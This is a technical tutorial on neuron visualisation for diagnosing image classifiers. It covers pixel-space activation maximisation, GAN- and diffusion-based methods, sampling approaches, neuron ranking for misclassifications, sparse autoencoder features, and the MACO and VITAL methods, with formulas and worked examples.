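# Diagnosing internal neurons in vision networks with sampling-based, GAN-based and end-to-end visualisation

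## What a neuron visualisation is and how the three kinds of method differ

Neuron visualisation, or feature visualisation, is a group of techniques for finding which images excite a single unit inside an image-recognition network. The approach borrows from neuroscience. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune recount in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) that in the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed test images to a cat while recording from one cell in its visual cortex, and found that the cell fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. The experiment is easier with an artificial network because the experimenter can measure any unit's response exactly and calculate how to alter an image so that the unit responds more strongly.

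Three kinds of method build on that calculation. End-to-end methods alter the pixels of an image directly. GAN-based methods alter the input to a trained image generator, which then produces the pixels. Sampling-based methods collect many different images that excite the unit, whereas a plain search finds only one.

### Networks, neurons and gradients

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. The picture is represented as numbers, three for every pixel (red, green and blue). Much early work in this field studied CaffeNet, a near-copy of the 2012 network AlexNet. CaffeNet takes pictures 227 pixels square, or 154,587 numbers, and returns 1,000 scores. Its categories come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose 2012 edition contains about 1.3 million images.

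Each layer between the picture and the scores is a large bank of simple calculations whose results feed the next layer. *How convolutional neural networks see the world* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes the convolutional layer, the characteristic layer of these networks. A filter, a small grid of weights, sits over one patch of the picture. The network multiplies each number in the patch by the matching weight, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. It repeats this with the same filter across the whole picture, and the resulting grid is one channel. First-layer filters typically respond to edges and coloured blobs, and deeper ones to shapes and parts of objects. The weights usually start random, and training adjusts them in small steps that reduce the errors on labelled pictures. Nobody chooses what a filter halfway through the network will respond to, so anyone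 who needs to know has to find out after training.

A neuron, or unit, is one of these computed numbers, or one whole channel. Its activation is the value it takes for a given picture. An output neuron scores one category, so it comes with a label. An internal neuron sits in an earlier layer and has no label. AlexNet has roughly 650,000 neurons in all. After the last layer, a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. People who visualise output neurons mostly work with the score before softmax. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) explains that the easiest way to raise a category's probability is often to lower its rivals' scores, which need not produce a picture of the category.

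Now suppose a neuron's activation for some photograph is 2.0, and that raising the red value of one pixel by 0.01 would lift it to 2.002. The ratio of the two changes, 0.2, is the gradient of the activation with respect to that red value. Backpropagation computes the gradient for all 154,587 pixel values in a single backward pass through the network. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights while the pictures stay fixed, whereas visualisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture.

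An image generator is a separate network that turns a vector of numbers, called the latent code, into a picture. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a discriminator, which estimates whether a picture came from the training collection. The generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator misclassifies. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. It makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each of many steps.

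### The diagnostic question

Someone debugging a network wants to know which images excite a given neuron, and whether those images explain a fault. The second question is harder. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune answered both for a CaffeNet they had trained on photographs with the colour channels in the wrong order, a bug that can easily go unnoticed in accuracy scores. The images they synthesised for its neurons also had the wrong colours. But they had planted the bug themselves, so they knew what to look for.

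Their other case is closer to real diagnosis. They synthesised pictures that made an image-captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and the pictures showed branches but no birds. This hinted at a bias, and they found stronger evidence when they erased the bird from a real photograph and the network still reported one. The test did not show whether the bias lay in the language part of the system or the image part.

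A sensible first step in finding what excites a neuron is to search existing photographs for those that activate it most. But we cannot tell from a photograph of a bird on a branch whether the neuron responds to the bird or the branch. Synthetic images are useful because they can contain one without the other.

### One formula for all the methods

Following the gradient of the activation alone does not work. Starting from random pixels, the search usually arrives at fine-grained noise that excites the neuron strongly and looks like nothing at all. Each of the methods therefore adds a preference for some images over others, apart from what the neuron does. This preference is the image prior. Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic Visualization for Deep Neural Networks Using Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, write the resulting search as

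maximise f(x) + λR(x) over all images x

Here x is the image, written as a list of its pixel values, and f(x) is the chosen neuron's activation for that image. R(x) is a score that is higher when the image fits the prior better, and λ is the weight on that score. A common choice is R(x) = −½‖x‖², which is minus half the sum of the squared pixel values, with mid-grey counted as zero. It penalises extreme pixels. Another choice is minus the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises speckle. Many papers define R as a penalty and put a minus sign before λ, which is equivalent.

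This old formula is still in use. *SALVE* (2025) combines the same two penalties with the activation of a sparse autoencoder feature, which is a direction in a layer's activations, learned so that only a few such directions are active at once. So f can be any number determined by the network's activations, not just a single neuron's value, provided it has a usable gradient. Better networks have not removed the need for a good R. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reports that visualisation methods still often yield repetitive patterns and artefacts that people cannot recognise.

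If λ is zero, the noise comes back. If λ is very large, the image reflects only R and carries no information about the neuron. At any value in between, a feature of the image may come from the neuron, the prior or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the image alone.

To get many images instead of one, a method can draw them at random, with better-scoring images more likely to turn up:

P(x) ∝ exp((f(x) + λR(x)) / T)

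P(x) is the probability density at image x. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side fixes only how likely images are relative to one another, which is all the samplers need. The function exp raises *e* to the power in the brackets, and T, a positive number, is the temperature. If two images have totals f(x) + λR(x) of 10 and 9, the better one is about 2.7 times as likely as the other at T = 1, about 22,000 times as likely at T = 0.1, and only 1.1 times as likely at T = 10. A sampler therefore stays close to the best-scoring images when T is low and accepts almost any image when T is high. As T falls towards zero, the density concentrates on the maximum (or on several, if they tie), so *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) treats maximisation as a limiting case of sampling.

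The temperature has a side effect that is easy to overlook: it divides the prior as well as the activation. Somebody who raises T to see more variety also loosens the standard of what counts as an acceptable image, and Jiang and colleagues do report noisy, unphysical images at high temperature. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by putting the dial on the activation only:

P(x) ∝ n(x) · exp(βf(x))

where n(x) is the density of natural images, as a diffusion model approximates it, and β is the strength of the pull towards high activation. Turning β down gives ordinary-looking pictures instead of static. It is still the same formula, with R(x) = log n(x), λ = T and β = 1/T.

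With this many dimensions, the highest-scoring image may resemble none of the samples. If we leave out the neuron, take R(x) = −½‖x‖² and set λ and T to 1, the highest-scoring image is flat grey. But each sample is static, with every pixel value drawn independently from a normal distribution. For CaffeNet's input size, practically all samples lie at a distance of about 393 from flat grey (the square root of 154,587). Zhou and colleagues call the general problem a typical-set mismatch, and argue from it that an optimised image can be an extreme stimulus, far from the natural images to which the neuron responds. The geometry is sound, but only a test on a given neuron can show how far its optimised image misleads.

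The search procedures are as closely related as the objectives. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, showed that a whole family of earlier methods repeats one step with different settings. In the symbols above, it reads

new x = x + ε₁ · (gradient of f) + ε₂ · (gradient of R) + ε₃ · (random noise)

In their version, log-probabilities replace f and R. The ε₁ term moves the image towards higher activation, the ε₂ term moves it towards something that looks like a picture, and the ε₃ term perturbs it so that it does not settle in one place. Setting both ε₂ and ε₃ to zero produces the meaningless noise described earlier, while setting only ε₃ to zero gives regularised maximisation. When all three are nonzero and in the right proportions, the step becomes an approximate sampler.

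### Two choices behind three names

The names "end-to-end", "GAN-based" and "sampling-based" mix the question of where a method searches with the question of what it returns.

The search can change pixels directly, as in the basic procedure of Olah and colleagues, or change the latent code given to a generator. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) uses the latent code, in a method called deep generator network activation maximization (DGN-AM). If h is the code and G(h) is the picture generated from it, DGN-AM maximises f(G(h)) + λR(h). The prior now has two parts, since R keeps the code within a normal range and the generator can only produce the kinds of picture it has learned.

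A visualisation method can return one maximum or many samples. LDAM (Langevin Dynamics Activation Maximization), the 2018 method of Jiang and colleagues, draws samples in pixel space. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* samples in the space of codes, and was motivated by the lack of variety in DGN-AM's images. For the category "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, DGN-AM kept producing a close-up of a single plant against green, although the real photographs vary a good deal.

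| | One maximum comes back | Many samples come back |
|---|---|---|
| **The search moves through pixels** | Basic feature visualisation (Olah and colleagues) | LDAM (Jiang and colleagues) |
| **The search moves through latent codes** | DGN-AM (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues) | Plug & Play Generative Networks (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues) |

The choice of column matters most when a neuron has several modes, meaning distinct kinds of image that excite it. Olah and colleagues found an internal neuron in GoogLeNet, a 2014-era classifier, that responded to cats, foxes and cars. A single optimised image could easily have shown just one of these. They found the mixture by optimising several images together, with an extra term that pushed the images apart, so even pixel optimisation can be adapted to fit the right-hand column. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2019), in *Sampling the "Inverse Set"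 of a Neuron*, also use optimisation to explore the set of all inputs that excite a neuron to a chosen level. They prefer it to random-walk sampling of the Plug & Play kind, which they judge very slow and, contrary to its inventors' claims, poor in diversity. "Sampling-based" is therefore best taken to mean any method that returns many images drawn from, or spread over, the set that excites the neuron.

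The term "GAN-based" also has to be read loosely. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla et al., 2025) adjusts a text prompt for Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, until the resulting picture excites the chosen neurons. The search uses no GAN, but the method belongs in the lower row because it works on a generator's input. LDAM can use a GAN-style discriminator as its R, but it searches over pixels. Methods often combine a learned prior with a search through latent codes, but either can be used without the other.

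### Where the comparison comes from

The three-way grouping comes from the last lines of the LDAM paper, where Jiang, Chan, Zhang and Canny concluded that sampling can help to "supplement existing end-to-end and GAN based methods". They did not define "end-to-end" or use the term anywhere else in the paper. They probably meant ordinary activation maximisation, which they contrast with their own method throughout. The literal meaning would not exclude DGN-AM, where the gradient also runs all the way from the neuron through the image to the code. From here on, "end-to-end" refers to methods that optimise the pixels directly, using gradients from the neuron and no learned image generator.

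Their comparison of sampling and GAN-based methods does not consider or cite *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, which had combined the two by joining Langevin sampling to a GAN-trained generator two years earlier. Their evidence is also narrower than the wording of their conclusion, because the case studies, on handwritten digits, tiny colour photographs and ImageNet, all show output neurons. The paper mentions better ways of "visualizing and labeling internal neurons in large networks" only as future work.

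## Choosing the neuron and collecting natural images first

If a network labels fireboats as lifeboats, the relevant output neurons are the two that score those categories. Choosing an internal neuron is harder, because ResNet-50, a common classifier, has 2,048 of them in its last internal layer alone. The practical approach is to start with the images the network gets wrong and trace the errors back to the neurons that contributed to them.

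### Ranking neurons by their contribution to the error

This is simplest in the last internal layer, because each class score is just a weighted sum of that layer's activations:

score of class i = Σₖ βᵢₖαₖ + bᵢ

Here αₖ is the activation of neuron k, βᵢₖ is the weight from that neuron to class i, and bᵢ is a constant. When the network prefers a wrong class to the right one, neuron k contributes

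(β_wrong,k − β_right,k) · αₖ

to the wrong class's lead. These contributions, plus the difference between the two constants, add up to exactly that lead.

Neurons in earlier layers have no direct weight to a class. The usual substitute is the gradient of the class score with respect to the neuron's activation, multiplied by the activation. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) used this product to pick the three most important sparse autoencoder features for each of 559 images, after discarding features that were active on more than 10% of image patches. The product only estimates the neuron's effect, since it assumes that the score changes at a constant rate as the activation is reduced to zero. *WWW* (2024) instead uses Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a neuron to many sets of other neurons. This avoids the assumption but takes more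 computation.

A ranking by contribution has a blind spot. A silent neuron contributes nothing, even if the network failed precisely because that neuron was silent.

### NeuroInspect's ranking, step by step

Ju, Park and Lee (2023), in *NeuroInspect*, look for the smallest change to the activations that would have given the right answer. They take the images of one class that the network misclassifies. For each image they create a list of corrections ω, with one number per neuron in the last internal layer, all starting at zero. Gradient descent then adjusts ω to minimise

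−log p(correct class | α + ω) + 0.1·|ω|₁ + 0.01·|ω|₂

The first term falls as the corrected activations make the right class more probable. The second sums the absolute values of the corrections, which keeps most of them at zero. The third discourages very large corrections. A correction is positive if the neuron's activation was too low for the right class and negative if it was too high.

They record the five top-ranked neurons for each image, then inspect every neuron that appears in the top five for at least 3% of the failing images.

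Suppose a tiny network has two classes, four neurons in its last internal layer and no constants, and labels a photograph of a fireboat as a lifeboat. The corrections below minimise the loss with its third term squared, as is usual for this kind of penalty.

| Neuron | Activation | Weight to lifeboat | Weight to fireboat | Contribution to the error | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | +2.1 | −0.97 |
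| B | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −1.0 | 0 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | +2.67 |
| D | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.4 | 0 |

The lifeboat score is 3.8 and the fireboat score is 2.3, and the contributions add up to the difference of 1.5. A ranks first by contribution and D second. C ranks first by correction, although it was inactive, because the fireboat score depends on it so heavily. If C responds to jets of water, a plausible diagnosis is that the network recognises fireboats partly by their water jets, and this boat had its hoses off. Ju and colleagues also use fireboats and water jets to explain false correlation.

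Suppose a larger network misclassifies 200 fireboat images. One neuron is in the top five for 120 of them (60%), a second for 30 (15%) and a third for 4 (2%). The 3% cut-off keeps the first two.

Counting recurrences is less informative when there are only two classes. The loss depends on the image only through the class probabilities, so the corrections then come out in the same order for every misclassified image of a class. With more classes, the order can change depending on which wrong classes have substantial probability. A ranking by contribution uses each image's own activations and can vary even with two classes, so it is worth computing both rankings. Computing the contributions for correctly classified images of the same class also helps, because a neuron that contributes just as strongly to the wrong class on those images is less likely to be causing the errors.

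The ranking does not identify the fault by itself. Ju and colleagues trained a network on bird photographs in which 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. They looked at visualisations of 30 of the 2,048 neurons and chose six that seemed to show water or forest. In a flower classifier, they found a neuron that responded to a watermark on photographs of sweet peas. They tried to automate the choice by scoring how closely each neuron's visualisation resembled its class. The score agreed with their choices on flowers and food but failed on waterbirds, because waterbirds really are associated with water. A person still has to decide which associations are legitimate before anyone tries to repair the network.

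### What to visualise: a position, a channel, a direction or a feature

In a convolutional layer, we can visualise a whole channel or one position in its grid. The activation at a single position depends on only part of the picture. In VGG-M, a 2014 classifier, that part grows from 7 pixels square in the first convolutional layer to 139 pixels square in the fifth. Maximising the activation at one position therefore produces a single instance of the pattern, while maximising the average over the channel tends to fill the picture with copies. If we chose the neuron by ranking those in a ResNet's last internal layer, the average is the natural choice, because each neuron there is already the average of one channel. We should use the same quantity for the natural and synthetic images, or their activations will not be comparable.

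Both choices assume that one channel stands for one thing, but many channels are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of image. For neuron 0 in the last internal layer of Ju and colleagues' ResNet-18, the top images and the synthetic pictures showed long diagonal lines (as on suspension bridges), round holes (as on saltshakers) and animal faces. If this neuron ranks high for a misclassified bridge, a picture of a dog's face accurately shows something the neuron responds to but doesn't help explain the error.

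The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. It can give each concept a direction, which is a combination of activations across the layer, and let these directions overlap, so that each neuron helps represent several concepts. This suggests visualising a direction v instead of a single neuron, by setting f(x) = v · a(x), where a(x) is the list of the layer's activations for image x.

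The right directions are hard to find. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) applied standard statistical methods to activations from a million ImageNet photographs. They recorded activations at one random grid position per photograph, because always using the middle would have favoured whatever people put in the centre of a picture. They first tested the methods on an artificial layer of striped filters that varied in known ways. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, recovered the filters' frequency, angle and phase, while principal component analysis missed the angle. On a real network, they studied only the first two layers, judged the results by eye and warned of confirmation bias.

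Sparse autoencoders have since become the main tool for this. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on one layer's activations. Its encoder turns a list of activations a into a usually longer list of feature values z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild a from z:

z = σ(W_enc(a − b)), â = W_dec z + b

The matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vector b are learned, and σ is a function that sets most values to zero. Training minimises the difference between a and â while keeping z sparse. Each feature has its own direction in W_dec, and we can visualise the feature by using its value in z as f.

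### How clear the features of vision autoencoders are

Some of the best-known evidence for preferring features to neurons comes from language models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet (2024). Another language model wrote an explanation of each one, then used that explanation to predict its activations. The features were significantly more interpretable on average.

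Results for vision are mixed. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features on the outputs of the image networks CLIP and DINOv2. They checked whether features were active on photographs that people had labelled with a given concept, such as a striped belly on a bird. Groups of up to three features matched the labels better than the best single feature, which fits the idea that one concept is often split between several features. They also edited photographs to change one attribute at a time and looked for the expected change in the matching features. On bird photographs, larger autoencoders of one common design matched the labels better but responded less well to the edits. One popular interpretability score differed little between trained and untrained autoencoders.

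Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted the language-model test to images. They captioned small patches of each image, and a language model used the captions to guess what a feature responded to and predict its activation on other images. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset, the average correlation between predicted and true activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. All 27 rebuilt the original activations well, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee clear features. But captions lose visual detail, which may explain some of the low scores. The human check covered only two features, and the correlation of 0.62 between the model's scores and people's came from 14 images, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87.

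People did better in experiments by Colin and colleagues, which had 377 participants after quality checks. In one task, participants studied a feature's synthetic picture, its nine top photographs and heatmaps of where it was active, then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median score was 86 for a network trained on labelled photographs and between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose networks of similar size. Participants who described features in words were most confident about those of DINOv2, which had the lowest score on the clicking task, so feeling that one understands a feature is poor evidence of understanding it.

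These three studies mainly compare autoencoders or networks with one another, so they do not show whether a vision feature is clearer than a neuron. A feature is worth trying when a neuron looks polysemantic, but the feature needs the same checks.

### Building the natural-image baseline

Before synthesising images, we should run the network on a large collection of photographs and record the target's activation for each, along with its class label and the position where the activation was highest. A histogram of these values shows whether the target is active on most images or only a few, and what counts as a high activation, which we need to know to interpret the activation of a synthetic picture. For the neurons in ResNet-18's last internal layer, Ju and colleagues found an average activation of 25.2 on each neuron's three best validation photographs. Their synthetic pictures reached 36.1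 after 650 optimisation steps, about 43% higher, so they show what activates the neurons more strongly than these photographs do.

The next step is to collect the images that activate the neuron most. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) used VGG-M and about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. For each neuron they kept at most 100 images, all with activations above 70% of the neuron's maximum, and cropped each to the neuron's receptive field. They then averaged the crops, giving more weight to those with higher activations. The average is sharp when the crops look alike and blurred when they vary a lot, so a blurred average is a quick warning that there may be several modes.

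They also measured how far a neuron favours particular classes:

class selectivity = (N − M) / (N − 1)

N is the number of images kept, and M is the smallest number of classes that together account for a chosen share of the activation. With 100 images, the index is 1 if one class is enough to reach that share, 0.81 if 20 classes are needed, and 0 if 100 are needed. A low value does not prove that a neuron is polysemantic, since a wheel detector would also be active across many classes.

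A neuron's top images can miss whole modes of its response. Imagine a neuron with a maximum activation of 25 that reaches 18 to 25 on thousands of dog faces and 10 to 16 on suspension bridges. The top 100 images will all be dogs, and so will everything above the 70% cut-off of 17.5. If the neuron had an activation of 14 on the misclassified photograph, dogs may have nothing to do with the error. We can divide the activation range into bands and look at a random selection from each, starting with the band that contains the failing images. We can also look at the top image from every class, so that a class with thousands of strong examples does not hide the rest. Wide bands are safer than a single hard threshold, which causes problems when a sampler has to satisfy it.

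### What natural images cannot settle

Even a full set of bands does not show which part of a photograph matters. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, measured how often this leads to wrong explanations. They asked models that can read images to describe autoencoder features from their top five photographs. They also tried steering, which gives the model a blank white image and adds the feature's direction to its internal activations. For one feature, the model described a bird on a branch among blossoms when given the top photographs, but a dense tangle of thin branches with berries when steered.

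They then inspected 300 features on which the two methods differed most. When heatmaps marked the active regions, the explanations from top photographs described a background feature as an animal in 125 cases for each of the two models tested. Covering the inactive regions completely reduced this to 23 cases for one model and 19 for the other. Steering made no such mistakes. The error rate for ordinary features is probably lower, since these were chosen for their large disagreements. Steering's explanations also did worse on most of the other measures, so it cannot fully replace top photographs. When collecting top images, covering the inactive regions as well as looking at a heatmap can reduce these mistakes, but it cannot separate two things that always occur together inside the active region.

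The other limit is the collection itself. If every boat in it was photographed by day, it cannot show that a neuron responds strongly to a boat's lights at night. When a pattern is missing from the top photographs, it can be hard to tell whether the collection lacks it or whether the photographs containing it rank low. For neuron 3 of ResNet-18, Ju and colleagues could not find spiders among the top photographs, although their synthetic pictures suggested that the neuron responded to them. They had optimised those pictures for a chosen class as well as for the neuron, so the spider may have come from the class. Measuring the neuron's activations on ImageNet's many spider photographs would test this directly. Testing a pattern that is absent from the collection requires finding or making a new image.

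## End-to-end methods: optimising the image itself

The basic end-to-end technique is activation maximisation, which Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, still build on the same loop:

1. Freeze the network's weights and choose a neuron with activation f(x).
2. Fill an image x with small random values around mid-grey.
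3. Run x through the network and record f(x).
4. Backpropagate to get g, the gradient of f with respect to every pixel value.
5. Replace x with x + ηg, where η is a small step size.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for a set number of steps, or until f(x) stops rising.

The optimisation runs for 1,000 steps in every case. It moves towards a local maximum, an image that no small change would make the neuron respond to more strongly, though a very different image may produce a stronger response. If the neuron outputs zero on the starting noise, its gradient is often zero too, in which case the image never changes. Maximising the neuron's value before the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, avoids this problem.

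### Why the plain loop produces noise

Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a neuron's activation. A linear neuron computes f(x) = w · x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel value and b is a constant. For a CaffeNet-sized input, it has 154,587 weights. If we raise each pixel value by 0.01 where its weight is positive and lower it by 0.01 where its weight is negative, and the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01, the activation rises by 0.01 × 0.01 × 154,587, or about 15. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, a person would hardly see the difference. Gradient ascent finds such changes immediately, and the objective does not favour a recognisable object over speckle.

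The network's architecture makes this worse. Many layers move their filters two or more pixels at a time, or summarise each small block of values with a single number (pooling). Some pixels therefore receive larger gradients than their neighbours, and a checkerboard pattern builds up. *Feature Visualization* describes this as an important but incomplete explanation of the noise. Long runs usually also reveal some of what the neuron detects, although the noise obscures it.

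### The L2 penalty and its pixel-level reading

The simplest remedy is the L2 penalty from the general formula, with mid-grey again counted as zero:

maximise f(x) − ½λ‖x‖²

At a maximum x*, the gradient of this expression is zero. The first part contributes ∇f(x*), the gradient of the activation, and the penalty contributes −λx*. So

∇f(x*) = λx*, which gives x* = ∇f(x*) / λ

For a linear neuron, the gradient is w everywhere, so the best image is x* = w/λ, the neuron's filter weights divided by λ. With weights of 0.6, −0.3 and 0 and λ = 2, the best pixel values are 0.3, −0.15 and 0. Doubling λ halves the image's contrast but leaves its pattern unchanged.

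The penalty turns step 5 of the loop into

new x = (1 − ηλ)x + ηg

so each step fades the image slightly towards grey and then adds the gradient. For a linear neuron this converges to w/λ from any starting image, as long as ηλ is between 0 and 2.

Deep networks are not linear, but the equation x* = ∇f(x*)/λ still holds at the maximum wherever the gradient exists. Each pixel's value is therefore proportional to how strongly the activation responds to a small change in that pixel. If λ = 2 and a pixel value is 0.3, raising it by 0.01 would raise the activation by about 0.006. If a pixel is darker than mid-grey, brightening it slightly would lower the activation.

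This reading applies to the synthetic image, and the gradient at a photograph may be quite different. The reading also fails at pixels clipped to the valid range. The penalty does not remove speckle, because a speckled gradient gives a speckled picture. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) note in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* that penalties on large pixel values curb extreme colours without making them realistic. A picture made with the L2 penalty is most useful for neurons in the first layer, where it shows the actual filter.

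### Smoothing, jitter and scaling

To remove speckle, we can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. The effect is easiest to calculate for a linear neuron, a single row of pixels and a penalty of ½λ times the sum of squared differences. If we split the filter into waves, the optimal picture contains each wave with strength

(strength in the filter) / (λ(2 − 2cos(2π/p)))

where p is the wavelength in pixels. The expression 2 − 2cos(2π/p) is 4 for a pattern that alternates every pixel and about 0.038 for a wave 32 pixels long. If the filter contains both equally, the L2 picture shows both equally, but the smoothed picture shows the broad wave about 104 times as strongly. A detector of fine mesh could look like a detector of soft blobs.

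Total variation uses absolute differences instead of squared ones. It penalises a sharp edge no more than a gradual change of the same height, so it preserves edges better than blurring does. In tests on CaffeNet, Nguyen and colleagues judged by eye that total variation worked as well alone as with jitter.

Jitter means shifting the image randomly before each optimisation step. In one implementation, the canvas is 272 pixels square and each step optimises a random window 227 pixels square. The objective is then to maximise the average activation over all the shifts. For a linear neuron, this is the same as averaging shifted copies of the filter. If every whole-pixel shift from −16 to 16 is equally likely, a pattern that alternates every pixel keeps only 3% of its strength, while a wave 200 pixels long keeps 96%. Jitter therefore suppresses noise, but it also removes evidence of the neuron's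 pixel-level preferences. Random scaling and rotation similarly hide precise preferences for size and angle. For example, an image optimised to activate the neuron at every angle from −5 to 5 degrees can't show a preference for exactly 2 degrees.

These remedies still leave many repeated fragments, such as ostrich heads without bodies. According to Nguyen and colleagues, each gradient step both strengthens the ostriches already in the picture and starts new ones. They reduced the repetition by smoothing heavily at first, which tends to give one blurred object in the middle, and then sharpening the centre more than the edges. The single central object therefore comes partly from this schedule. Repetition is also weak evidence about a network, because this kind of optimisation tends to produce it anyway. Zhu and Cangelosi nevertheless interpret repeated ladybirds and butterflies in their pictures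 for MobileNet, a small classifier, as a sign that it relies on local features.

### Fourier parameterisation

We can also write an image as a sum of waves with different frequencies and directions. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its crests fall. Fourier parameterisation optimises the coefficients z of these waves and rebuilds the pixels at each step:

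x = F⁻¹(s · z)

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves together, and s is a list of scaling factors that are larger for low frequencies. With plain gradient ascent, each scaling factor multiplies its wave's growth rate by the factor squared, so broad shapes appear before fine texture. If each factor is one divided by the frequency, for example, a wave with 100 cycles across the picture grows 10,000 times more slowly than a wave with one cycle, given equal gradients in pixel space.

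The scaling is essential because, without it, plain gradient ascent on the Fourier coefficients takes the same steps as in pixel space, apart from the overall step size. Zhu and Cangelosi credit the Fourier representation itself with suppressing noise, but their printed algorithm has no scaling factors. With plain gradient ascent, any improvement would have to come from something else, such as the random transformations in the same loop.

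It is less clear whether the scaled version adds a preference or just speeds up the search. For a linear neuron with an L2 penalty on the pixels there is only one maximum, so the parameterisation can't change the final answer. In a deep network, which has many maxima, the parameterisation affects which one the search reaches. *Feature Visualization* leaves the question open, but reports fewer high-frequency patterns even without any other regulariser. Its full recipe takes 2,560 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. At each step it shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

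### MACO: natural magnitudes, free phases

This recipe worked well on the networks of its time but poorly on later ones. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and exchanges information between all of them. The resulting pictures had far more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs.

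Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over natural images and optimises only the phases:

maximise the average of f(τ(F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)))) over the phases φ

Here r is the list of fixed magnitudes, and τ is a random transformation that adds a little noise and crops the image to about a quarter of its area. The optimisation runs for 256 steps by default. The method leaves the phases free because people recognise objects mainly by phase.

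Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the sum of the squared pixel values, so an L2 penalty would be the same for every image MACO can draw. The same is true of a penalty on squared differences between neighbours, which explains why MACO needs no λ. For a linear neuron without random transformations, the activation is, up to constants, the sum over all waves of

r · m · cos(φ − θ)

where m and θ are the magnitude and phase of that wave in the filter. The best choice is φ = θ for every wave. The picture therefore copies the filter's phases and replaces its magnitudes with those of an average photograph. Suppose a neuron responds only to a fine grating. MACO can't draw the grating alone, because it has to include all the other waves at their natural strength. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that showing a spurious feature may require an image with an unnatural spectrum, which matters for diagnosis.

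MACO can also average the pixel gradients over the whole run and use the result as a transparency mask, fading out areas where the gradients were small. This helps hide the filler that the fixed magnitudes force into the image.

The constraints lower the activation. On one vision transformer, the full method reached an average class score of 5.1. Removing the mask and the crops raised the score to 8.2, and also removing the noise raised it to 11.7, but each step made the pictures less similar to photographs of the class. A higher activation therefore does not mean that a picture is more natural.

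Fel and colleagues also ran a study with 174 participants. Each participant saw two copies of a photograph with a different part covered, and guessed which copy activated an output neuron more. Compared with seeing no picture, seeing MACO pictures without the mask multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5, and seeing those with the mask about doubled them. The older Fourier pictures gave no significant improvement. The study covered 19 classes and no internal neurons, so it does not show that MACO helps with unlabelled neurons. MACO has since become a baseline for samplers built on diffusion models.

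### VITAL: matching the activations of photographs

VITAL, an end-to-end method by Görgün and colleagues, optimises the image to match its distribution of activations to that of a set of reference photographs, rather than to maximise activation.

VITAL uses 50 random training photographs of the class as references for an output neuron. For an internal neuron, it cuts training photographs into patches and uses the 50 that activate the neuron most, taking at most one from each photograph. It runs the references through the network and records each channel's values at all positions in several layers. For each channel, it sorts each reference's values and averages the sorted lists rank by rank, from highest to lowest. At every optimisation step, it pairs the values of the image being optimised with these averages by rank and adjusts the image to reduce the mean squared difference.

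Suppose a channel responds to eyes and has four positions. Its sorted values, averaged over the reference photographs, are 0, 0, 1 and 6, because each photograph shows one eye clearly. A picture full of eyes might have 0, 4, 4.5 and 5. The differences are 0, 4, 3.5 and −1, so the loss is (0 + 16 + 12.25 + 1)/4, or about 7.3. Reducing the loss means weakening two of the eyes and strengthening the third, which discourages repetition. Sorting discards the positions, so this loss does not directly control where the eye goes. Görgün and colleagues report unrealistic local structure in some pictures, including one of a Persian cat, and difficulty with complex scenes such as ambulances.

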